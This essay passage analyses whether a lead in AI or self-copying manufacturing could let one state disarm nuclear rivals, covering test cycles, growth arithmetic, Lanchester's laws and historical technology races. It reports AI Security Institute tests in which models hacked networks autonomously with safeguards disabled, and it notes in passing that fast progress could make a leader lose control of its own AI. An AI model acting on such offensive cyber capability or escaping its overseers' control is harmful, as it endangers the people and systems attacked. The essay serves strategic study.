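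The companies that develop products fastest build successive versions rather than trying to get everything right on paper. GAO describes leading commercial firms iterating quickly with digital models and physical prototypes, including 3D-printed parts. Kaehler had recommended much the same approach thirty years earlier. These firms can work this way because they already own the tools to build each version, which people designing something before it can be built do not have.

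### What AI can check before anything is built

Mathematics and software are different because a computer can check some results as soon as it produces them. In a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every step of a proof and rejects any that does not follow. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits this kind of checking with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science, and expects other fields to speed up only to the extent that they can remove their own bottlenecks. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better than people, and concludes that mathematics can then be done entirely on computers, while physical evidence and validation become tighter constraints in other fields.

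Engineers can use the same methods on a weapon's software. They could prove, for example, that a drone's control program never sends two contradictory commands to a motor. That would remove many of the bugs Kaehler had in mind, and do so before the breakthrough. His comparison with software is therefore weaker than it was in 1996, at least for programs whose purpose someone can state exactly.

A formal proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a flight-control program wrongly assumes that air flows smoothly over the wing, the program can meet it and the aircraft can still crash. The chip industry already uses formal checks and still gets most of its chips wrong the first time. AI could help by writing better specifications and finding forgotten assumptions, but it can't supply measurements that nobody has taken.

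Surveys suggest that this difference already affects research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection.

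The backlog may be growing only because scientists have more ideas, some of them not worth testing, and not because experiments have become slower. The survey also recruited people through online panels, which may have favoured frequent users of AI. Still, a growing backlog is what one would expect if AI made designing easier much faster than it made testing easier. A state using AI to design weapons before it can build them could end up with thousands of promising designs and no good way to tell which ones would work.

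Checking AI's output also uses up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. Formal rules can settle a mathematical proof, he said, but to test a protein's predicted function, researchers have to make the protein and try it in a living system. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a conversation among ten people at Google DeepMind, covers the same problem, and its introduction calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

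Automated laboratories could eventually speed up physical testing. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that today's automated labs are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry experiment, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Weapons tests vary just as widely in difficulty. A robot could test thousands of small batteries or motors in parallel, but an exercise with hundreds of drones needs a large area and is hard to hide from satellites.

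AI would probably shorten the analysis and redesign in each test cycle more than the trial. If a cycle takes two months of analysis and redesign followed by a one-month trial, making the analysis and redesign instant would make testing three times as fast. If the trial takes two months and the rest takes one, testing would be only one and a half times as fast. The T-7A's ejection system would have gained more than in either example, since a sled run is very short and most of the 15 months went on other things. Programmes with long trials, such as tests of how materials age, would gain much less.

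### Weapons that could work when first built

Software weapons have the best chance of working the first time, because engineers with an accurate copy of the target can test them thoroughly before the breakthrough. But a program that works perfectly on one version of an air-defence network may have no effect a month later if the network has been updated.

Simple physical weapons come next, particularly copies of existing ones in better materials. Like the uranium gun, they can succeed without a full trial if designers have measured the materials, tested the parts and left generous margins. Armour, ammunition and slow uncrewed aircraft probably belong in this group. Designers would have to wait for the new tools to produce the first samples before measuring the materials, but that might take only days. They could also prepare several versions of each design in advance to suit different measurements.

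A large force of cheap devices can also tolerate many failures. If 30 percent of a state's new drones break down at random, it can build 43 percent more to get the force it wanted. But extra production doesn't help if every drone has the same design fault, such as a guidance system that fails when the enemy jams a certain frequency. So self-copying factories are a much better answer to Kaehler's point about manufacturing errors than to his point about bugs.

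Weapons are least likely to work the first time if they operate near physical limits, depend on effects nobody has measured, or need many different parts to work together against a resisting enemy. Examples include fast, highly manoeuvrable aircraft, swarms that must coordinate themselves under attack, and most systems for finding hidden submarines or intercepting missiles. A state would need such detection and interception systems to disarm a nuclear power. It could test them against its own submarines and missiles, but it would not know how well they worked against an enemy's until it attacked.

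## How long a technological lead lasts and what it is worth

Even if every new weapon works, the leading state has to use its advantage before a rival catches up. The lead is the time between the leader's breakthrough and its nearest rival's, and its value depends on how fast the leader can build a force and fight with it. A one-month lead could decide a war if the force takes a week to build, but it means very little if the force takes ten years.

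### The ratio of forces

Suppose two states begin with equal stocks of self-copying machinery, and both stocks double at the same rate. The leader gets some doublings in before its rival starts, and after that neither gains on the other. As long as both stocks keep growing,

leader's stock ÷ rival's stock = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | One-month lead | One-year lead | Four-year lead |
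|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.06 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| One month | 2 to 1 | About 4,000 to 1 | Leader reaches its limit first |
| One week | 20 to 1 | Leader reaches its limit first | Leader reaches its limit first |
| One day | About a billion to 1 | Leader reaches its limit first | Leader reaches its limit first |

The table assumes that each state starts with a kilogram of machinery and runs out of resources at 10 million tonnes. In most of the cases with fast doubling, the leader has stopped growing before its rival begins. With daily doubling and a one-month lead, however, the leader has about a million tonnes when the rival has its first kilogram, and reaches the limit a little over three days later.

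Gubrud used the same arithmetic in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He wrote that each generation of replicators a state misses puts it behind by roughly 2 to 1. He thought a generation might take as little as 15 minutes, in which case an hour's delay would put the state behind by 16 to 1.

If machinery doubles every year, roughly the rate Binder described in his interview with Moorhouse, a month's lead gives the leader only 6 percent more of it. A rival that started with 6 percent more factories would cancel that advantage. If machinery doubles every week, the rival would need to start with twenty times as many factories.

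The two sides' stocks may grow at different rates, and over a long race a small difference in growth rate matters more than a short head start. A follower whose stock doubles every ten months will overtake a leader whose stock doubles every twelve, even if the leader began a year earlier. But the follower will be the weaker side for its first five years, which is a long time.

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple way to calculate how much a given ratio of weapons is worth in battle. If every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon, each side loses weapons at a rate proportional to the number the enemy has, so a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If A weapons fight B equally good ones to the finish, and A is larger, the winner has √(A² − B²) left. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College,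 applies Lanchester's laws to the fighting in Ukraine.

With a ratio of 1.06 to 1, the leader wins but loses two-thirds of its force, which would leave it in no condition to fight the next rival. At 2 to 1 it loses about 13 percent, and at 20 to 1 about 0.1 percent. Only the last looks much like a decisive advantage.

In real battles, armies can seldom use all their weapons at once, and defenders can dig in. Quality also matters, although under Lanchester's law a side outnumbered twenty to one needs weapons 400 times as effective to compensate. Scharre (2015), in *Disruptive Change in Warfare*, told the US Senate that even a small edge, such as a sensor or missile with slightly longer range, can lead to dramatically different outcomes. A leader with a month of better engineering might therefore do better than the ratio of 1.06 suggests, but so might a follower that has found a better design.

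### How quickly the advantage disappears

The huge ratios in the table are temporary, because the rival keeps doubling after the leader runs short of materials or energy, and eventually catches up. The next table shows this for daily doubling and a 30-day lead, with the same limit for both sides.

| Days since the leader's breakthrough | Leader's stock | Rival's stock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 million tonnes | 1 kilogram | About a billion to 1 |
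| 34 | 10 million tonnes | 16 kilograms | About 600 million to 1 |
| 50 | 10 million tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | About 9,500 to 1 |
| 57 | 10 million tonnes | 134,000 tonnes | 75 to 1 |
| 60 | 10 million tonnes | 1.1 million tonnes | 9 to 1 |
| 62 | 10 million tonnes | 4.3 million tonnes | 2 to 1 |
| 64 | 10 million tonnes | 10 million tonnes | 1 to 1 |

The leader has overwhelming superiority for about a month, the length of its lead. Faster copying increases the advantage but doesn't prolong it. The ratio of forces eventually approaches the ratio of resources. If the rival, or a coalition of rivals, controls twice as much material and energy as the leader, it pulls ahead by day 64 and finishes with twice the leader's stock.

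If both sides double every week, the leader keeps a 20-to-1 advantage for most of the build-up. After the leader reaches its limit, the ratio halves every week, and the advantage is gone in about a month.

Drexler's argument requires only a temporary lead, provided the advantage is overwhelming while it lasts. But the leader has to win before the lead ends. The atomic campaign that Harmon and his fellow officers studied in 1949 would alone have taken about 30 days, and they did not expect it to end the war.

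Theft can shorten the time during which only the leader has a usable force. In the earlier example, a leader with finished designs needs 12 months of testing and one month of production. Suppose a rival reaches its own breakthrough two years later. If the rival has to do the same testing, the leader alone has a usable force for 24 months. If the rival steals designs that the leader has already tested, it can go straight to production, which cuts that period to 12 months.

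### Leads in past weapons races

Bostrom tabulated strategically important technology races in *Superintelligence*. The gap between the first country and the second was often short:

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
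| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

The lead in hydrogen bombs was longer if one counts only modern two-stage designs, which the Soviet Union first tested in 1955. None of these leads let either country disarm the other. At the growth rates in the earlier table, however, some of them would have given the leader an enormous advantage. If production doubled every week, the four months between the first Soviet and American satellites would give a production ratio of about 170,000 to 1.

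A leading project can also help its rivals. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American output in 1944, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), and without it the Soviet Union could not have stolen its secrets and built a bomb so quickly. But even with spies inside the project, the Soviet Union needed four more years, because it still had to obtain uranium and build reactors.

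HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that entered service in 1906, made every older battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own, and Britain had more of them than anyone else. Germany had a ship of the new type in service about three years later. Britain could build only a few a year in the meantime, so being first gave it a fairly small advantage.

The longest recent lead is probably in stealth aircraft. The American F-117 entered service in 1983, and no other country had a stealth fighter in service until China in 2017. Even this 34-year lead did not allow the United States to disarm Russia or China.

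### Why Gubrud expected rivals to arrive together

Gubrud thought a long lead in molecular manufacturing was unlikely, mainly because of the cost of getting there early. Laboratories in many countries are working on the chemistry, electronics and biology that assemblers would need, so the breakthrough gets easier every year. A country that wants it early has to pay for everything that others would later get cheaply. If each year sooner doubled the cost, for instance, reaching it three years sooner would cost eight times as much. He concluded that even countries unable to afford a Manhattan Project might not be far behind.

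He also expected most governments to be sceptical until success was fairly close. Research would then have to fund itself through useful products, and the industry would develop in several countries at once. A real race would begin only when assemblers seemed within reach of, say, a five-year effort. The winner would have "at most a few years" to decide what to do with its lead.

The cost argument is weaker than it looks, since the Manhattan Project took a small share of national output and a rich government that was frightened enough could pay many times that. The speed of replication is a more serious problem for the argument. A few years is a short lead in ordinary industry, but by Gubrud's own estimate replicators could use up the available resources in hours or days, so a lead of three weeks would be enough to leave a rival with practically nothing. On these assumptions, the balance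 would hold only if rivals developed replicators within days of each other, and a steep cost curve does not make that likely.

Gubrud partly accepted this, finding it very plausible that a nation with a sufficient lead could disarm every rival. His doubts about a decisive lead therefore depend a good deal on nuclear weapons and on politicians' reluctance to attack.

### How quickly other countries copy a technology

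Rivals can also catch up by copying, and some technologies are much easier to copy than others. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that technologies with a commercial market spread faster, because companies sell them abroad and foreign companies imitate them for profit. Nineteenth-century railways could move armies, but merchants wanted them too, and so many countries soon had dense networks that none kept a lasting military edge. Stealth technology spread very slowly because it has no civilian customers, is expensive and depends on classified knowledge. Horowitz calls it an outlier even among military technologies.

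He expects the same difference within AI. Image recognition resembles what companies already sell, so armies everywhere could get it. Software that coordinates a whole battle has no obvious civilian equivalent, so it might give its first owner a longer-lasting advantage. He was writing about narrow systems, each built for one task, and only briefly considered more general AI. He thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead in general AI to secure its position before others caught up.

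A country can have a technology and still use it badly. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were attached to battleships and wanted the aircraft mainly to spot for their guns. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and overtook Britain. The Soviet Union then tried for decades to do the same and failed. A leader may therefore lose its advantage because of its own habits, or keep it because rivals cannot reorganise.

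Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, accept that general-purpose technologies come mainly from civilian industry but dispute that laggards will necessarily catch up. In the case of electricity, which they studied, the first practical industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but American factories did not get the full benefit until the 1920s, after they had rearranged their machines around separate motors. Armed forces were also slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but its worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains disliked taking orders from the shore.

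Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, which shows how long a technological gap can last. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, but it had no leading electrical companies of its own and relied on foreign suppliers for important parts. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men.

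Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, which have far fewer uses. The first modern submarine entered American service in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet by 1913. Russia had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some of them as good as any foreign model, so general backwardness does not fully explain its failure with electricity. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that this is only one comparison, but it is well chosen.

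This history both supports and weakens Drexler's argument. The country with the stronger industrial base can keep its lead for decades, much longer than Gubrud expected. But if the military benefits also take decades to arrive, there is no sudden advantage. Self-copying factories might remove much of this delay, since they could replace old equipment quickly and start with improved copies of familiar weapons. They would not overcome resistance to new ways of working, such as naval captains' reluctance to take orders by radio.

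The study also suggests that people who design weapons in advance may misjudge which uses of a technology will matter. In the 1880s and 1890s, popular writers and some engineers expected electric rays that would destroy armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who had more than 130 inventions and championed electricity at sea, said in 1904 that radio had no military use. Electricity instead proved important for communications, controlling guns and running factories, so a state that had stockpiled designs for death rays would have gained nothing from being first.

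### The spread of cheap drones

Drones fit Horowitz's account of commercial technology quite well. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. Armies can turn many civilian models into weapons. The United States pioneered the armed drone, but Bateman and Feldstein (2026), in *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, ask whether it has since fallen behind. Drones are now a defining weapon in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. Two former White House security staffers, quoted in The American Conservative's *The United States Is Losing the Drone Warfare Competition*, think no American or European military can mass-produce drones as cheap and adaptable as those now in use.

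The war between the United States and Iran in early 2026 tested how much an older kind of lead, in air power, was worth against missiles and drones. In *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre reports that American forces dominated the skies and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, about 110 drones a day. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and seven American service members died. When Scharre wrote, the Iranian government was still in power and controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

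He concludes that the United States will not have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. The war supports at least part of this. Iran was far weaker by every usual measure but could keep hitting back, and 39 days of bombing is longer than the one-month lead in the examples above. But Iran could not stop the bombing, and American losses were small. The United States had an enormous advantage, even though its government did not achieve its aims.

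Drones are also an imperfect guide to how assemblers would spread. Drones spread because companies sold the parts to anyone. A government with the first nanofactory could refuse to sell it, which would prevent buyers from reverse-engineering it. But the government would give up a great deal of income, and its own companies would press it to sell.

### Whether faster progress makes a lead more valuable

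If technology advanced much faster, a short lead might give as large an advantage as a long one does now. Kokotajlo (2019) argues this about AI in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He starts from Christiano's expectation that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo sees at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could pull far enough ahead to dominate, although many people infer from such gradual, widely shared progress that nobody could.

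He claims that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it stood 30 years earlier. He suggests imagining Germany in 1939, with its aircraft and tanks, sent back to 1910. If progress runs 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years would be equivalent to those 30 years, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months would be.

He uses a simple model to explain how one project could get so far ahead. Every project can use all public discoveries, plus any it has made and kept secret. The leader only has to build up more secrets than any single rival. It doesn't have to discover more than everyone else combined, because it can also use whatever the others publish.

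As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 public discoveries, the leader adds ten secret ones a year, and each of nine rivals adds nine. After five years the leader can use 1,050 discoveries and each rival 1,045, although the rivals together have made eight times as many new ones as the leader. The gap keeps growing, but it is only half a percent. To become decisive, it would need some kind of feedback in which having more discoveries helps a project make new ones faster. Kokotajlo says adding such feedback would widen the gap very quickly.

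If the nine rivals pooled their secrets, they would have 405 to the leader's 50. Kokotajlo replies that such a coalition would be hard to organise because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive lead. This second point is valid but limited, because people who worry about one project taking over do not usually mean a coalition of most of the world's governments.

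Kokotajlo imagines a lead that shrinks to six months and says this would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, it would be like 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well short of the 30 he needs. Germany in 1939 also had 30 years' worth of newer factories, equipment and trained officers, whereas a laboratory three years ahead in AI has better software and many ideas, but no matching lead in factories unless someone has built them.

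A technological lead becomes more valuable only if production speeds up more than rivals' research and copying do. If all of these go ten times faster, a four-year lead shrinks to about five months, and a doubling of forces that took a year takes about five weeks. The leader still has time for four doublings, so the ratio of forces remains 16 to 1.

Kokotajlo expects this because spying depends on people and institutions that will not move ten times faster. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* adds that a project run entirely by AI systems would have no human researchers for a foreign service to recruit. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a spy can steal an AI model as a file. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being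 able to keep out the most capable states. A company's customers can also train a rival model on the answers they get from the company's model, without stealing anything.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also make the more basic objection that there may be no particular level of AI that gives its owner command over everyone below it, though advocates of a race often write as though there were. AI at level 30 might let a country dominate one at level 15 but be of little use against one at level 29. They think sabotage or missile strikes on data centres could also keep a leader from getting far enough ahead to dominate.

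This is a good objection to the idea of a finishing line, but its strength again depends on speed. A one-month lead is one level if each level takes a month, and fifteen levels if each takes two days. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no government would have the advantage. They describe their overall conclusion as a modest reduction in the expected benefits of racing, which seems about right.

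A lead in software can vanish in a day if a rival steals or copies the software. Factories take longer to copy, so a leader that had already used its better software to build machines would be harder to catch.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could grow to make up most of the world economy. It could not under ordinary exponential growth, because two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all work, more output can be used to build more workers, and growth may get faster as an economy gets larger. The larger economy would then grow faster than the others, and its share of the world economy would rise.

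The essay's equation for such growth is Y = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40, and they don't trade with or copy each other.

| Growth of the larger bloc | Ratio of output |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5 to 1 |
| Doubled | 2 to 1 |
| Ten times larger | 6 to 1 |
| A hundred times larger | 51 to 1 |

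If the United States kept its present quarter of world output and stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader that cuts itself off therefore needs more than half of world output to stay ahead. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, since a relative gain like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would give it about 70 percent, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would reduce the leader's output at first. But if output were doubling every few weeks, the leader might recover from a threefold loss in little more than a month.

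Forethought finds one objection to the idea that a single country could outgrow the rest most convincing, which is that other countries would copy its technology. American AI would be most valuable where it could direct workers and machines, and most of the world's workers and machines are in other countries. An American company might therefore teach a German factory to build self-copying robots, which would multiply in Germany. A government could forbid this, but its own companies would lose very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

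Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, which would be enough for military dominance. World output has historically doubled about every 30 years, so a country one doubling ahead would be about 30 years ahead. This can hold only if the smaller country can't copy the larger one's technology. American output is about eight times Britain's, or three doublings, but nobody thinks British technology is 90 years behind American technology.

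A company could try the same thing on a smaller budget. In Forethought's example, it buys $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before others match its AI. If the machinery doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion by then, more than the $400 trillion everyone else has. If it doubled once a year, the company would have $1.7 trillion. Forethought expects growth closer to yearly doubling at first, though according to a later note, faster growth is more plausible if AI software has already improved greatly.

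An economic lead obtained in this way would also be temporary. The leader would slow down as it approached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up, as in the race between two stocks of replicators. The leader could avoid this by claiming new resources while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could make its lead permanent. Forethought deliberately does not consider whether other countries would use force to prevent this. Several of them have nuclear weapons, and they would have months or years of warning.

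## Whether a new arsenal could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country with a huge lead in factories or AI could still lose its largest cities within an hour if it attacked a nuclear-armed rival. Its advantage is decisive only if it can prevent that loss or is willing to accept it. Katzke and Futerman count an advantage as decisive only if it undermines nuclear deterrence, but they assume rather than show that superintelligence would do so.

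### Why a few surviving warheads can deter

A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. This requires only some surviving warheads, a way to deliver them and a way to order their use, even if the state has fewer weapons than the attacker and can't win the war. In a 1990 joint statement that Katzke and Futerman quote, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentive to strike first by giving priority to "highly survivable systems".

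Nuclear states protect their weapons in different ways. The United States has bombers as well as missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. An attacker has to disable all of its rival's nuclear weapons at nearly the same moment, because the rival can fire back with any that are left.

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might change nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy said that disputes between nuclear states depend less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times richer than North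 Korea. Yet the United States has not been able to dictate to Russia or North Korea on matters they consider vital.

### How close to perfect an attack must be

A simple formula gives the number of warheads that would reach the attacker:

warheads arriving = arsenal × share that survives the attack × share that gets past the defences

Suppose a state has 300 warheads, about as many as France. An attack that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 15. If missile defences stop 90 percent of those, an average of 1.5 arrive. The next table also gives the chance that none arrives, assuming each warhead survives or fails independently.

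| Arsenal | Destroyed before launch | Intercepted | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 percent | 90 percent | 1.5 | 22 percent |
| 300 | 99 percent | 90 percent | 0.3 | 74 percent |
| 300 | 99 percent | 99 percent | 0.03 | 97 percent |
| 3,000 | 95 percent | 90 percent | 15 | Less than one in a million |
| 3,000 | 99 percent | 90 percent | 3 | 5 percent |
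| 3,000 | 99 percent | 99 percent | 0.3 | 74 percent |

To have a 99 percent chance of escaping untouched, an attacker whose defences stop 90 percent of incoming warheads has to destroy about 99.97 percent of the 300 warheads before launch, which in practice means all of them.

Warheads do not survive independently of one another, because many travel together. Suppose the 300 are on five submarines with 60 each, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each submarine. The average number of warheads arriving is still 1.5, but the attacker has a 77 percent chance of sinking all five submarines and suffering no retaliation. If one submarine escapes, about six warheads get through. A state that puts its whole arsenal on a few vessels therefore gives an attacker better odds of escaping retaliation than the average suggests, although a failed attack brings heavier retaliation.

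Nuclear strategists disagree about how much these differences matter. The dominant view among academics, according to Winter-Levy, is that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be almost pointless, since the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long followed another view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If each arriving warhead destroys one city, the attacker in the table's top row has an 81 percent chance of losing no more than two. Most governments would find that loss appalling, though one that otherwise expected to lose everything might not.

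### Two forecasts of a disarming attack

Gubrud wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that an advanced nanotechnic power could probably disarm "even the present United States with assured impunity". Aschenbrenner made almost the same claim about AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be enough, and plausibly just months.

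Both expected better sensors to find hidden submarines, tiny machines to sabotage weapons, and automated factories to produce interceptors in enormous numbers. Gubrud also proposed shelters for the population. Neither estimated the chance that enough of these methods would work on the same day, although the claim that a new arsenal could overcome nuclear deterrence depends on it.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

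Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels farther, but the sea distorts it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint evidence from many sources, such as sonar, the slight magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellite radar images of wakes. Underwater drones could collect more evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "transparent ocean". Gubrud thought this outcome was inevitable once replicators had filled the sea with miniature sensors.

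A self-copying industry could make enough sensors. If each could detect a submarine within one kilometre, about 140 million would cover the world's oceans. At 10 kilograms each, they would weigh 1.4 million tonnes, about a seventh of the 10-million-tonne force in the earlier examples. Placing them and keeping them working would be harder. Some would have to sit in waters that Russia or China patrols, where those countries could destroy them or feed them false signals. Small underwater vehicles also have limited endurance and can't easily communicate in secret.

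Better science could reduce the number of sensors needed. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had its first deployment. One possible route is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. AI has shown some promise in the search for such materials, but the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough and says that nobody can yet quantify how much AI will speed up this kind of science. Faster research would also help the engineers who make submarines harder to detect.

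The Cold War is a partial precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. But Winter-Levy said the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. He also cited a study by Tom Stefanick that concludes missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

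Missiles on trucks are more exposed because satellites can photograph them. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to sorting through them. But a truck keeps moving after the satellite has passed. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would narrow the search. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area, which is why Winter-Levy counts faster trucks as a serious countermeasure that requires no advanced technology.

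Netting, tunnels and decoys are also cheap. If a country has 100 launchers and 900 convincing decoys, an attacker that can't tell them apart has to destroy all 1,000. Lalwani cited the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who has argued that AI could improve deception enough to offset its improvements to surveillance. Hendrycks and colleagues list this kind of AI deception, a "fog of war machine", among the weapons a leading state might use. A threatened state could use it at least as well, since it only needs to leave the attacker unsure.

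### Sabotage by very small machines

Gubrud's most original suggestion was that a state could send insect-sized devices into a rival's territory in peacetime. They might swarm onto the rival's weapons at an appointed time or quietly disable them at critical points. Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of stealthy, mouse-sized drones doing much the same. This would appeal to an attacker because the rival would get no warning of incoming missiles and could not launch sabotaged weapons, however quickly its leader reacted.

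An attacker would struggle to keep its devices hidden for long enough. If it sends in 10,000 and each has a one in a thousand chance of being noticed, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is about one in 22,000. The rival might not understand what it had found, but Gubrud thought such a discovery could be its last warning before it was disarmed. The rival could then inspect its weapons, seal their hangars and send more submarines to sea. The devices would have great trouble following the submarines there, unless they had already boarded in port.

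### Sabotage by software

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disrupt a rival's nuclear command and communications, though also the most uncertain. An attacker might blind the satellites and radars that detect launches, or stop an order to retaliate from reaching the missile crews. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 separate systems, some of which probably have undiscovered flaws. Even a temporary failure could give the attacker time to hunt for the submarines and trucks that carry missiles.

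The best recent evidence on AI's abilities comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

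This is very rapid progress for eight months, and at that price a government could run thousands of attacks at once. But the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test also involved no nuclear systems. A nuclear command network has defenders, backup systems that run different software, and some parts that may not be digital. To disarm a state, an attacker would have to get into enough of these systems, stay unnoticed, and make them all fail at the chosen moment.

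AI will also help defenders, though perhaps more slowly. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The gap is probably wider for nuclear networks, because few governments would let an AI system change the software on its own. By September, software makers had issued security fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

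Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions for what to do if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the national leadership appeared to be gone. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so an attacker who knew exactly where they were might still be unable to destroy them.

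### Mass-produced interceptors

Missile defence has less than half an hour to find and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. The United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Winter-Levy said it might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Self-copying factories would remove much of the cost problem. If each interceptor independently has an even chance of hitting its target, firing ten at each warhead lets through about one warhead in a thousand, and firing twenty lets through about one in a million. Firing twenty at each of 1,500 warheads would take 30,000 interceptors. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile, so by this arithmetic his shield would stop practically every warhead.

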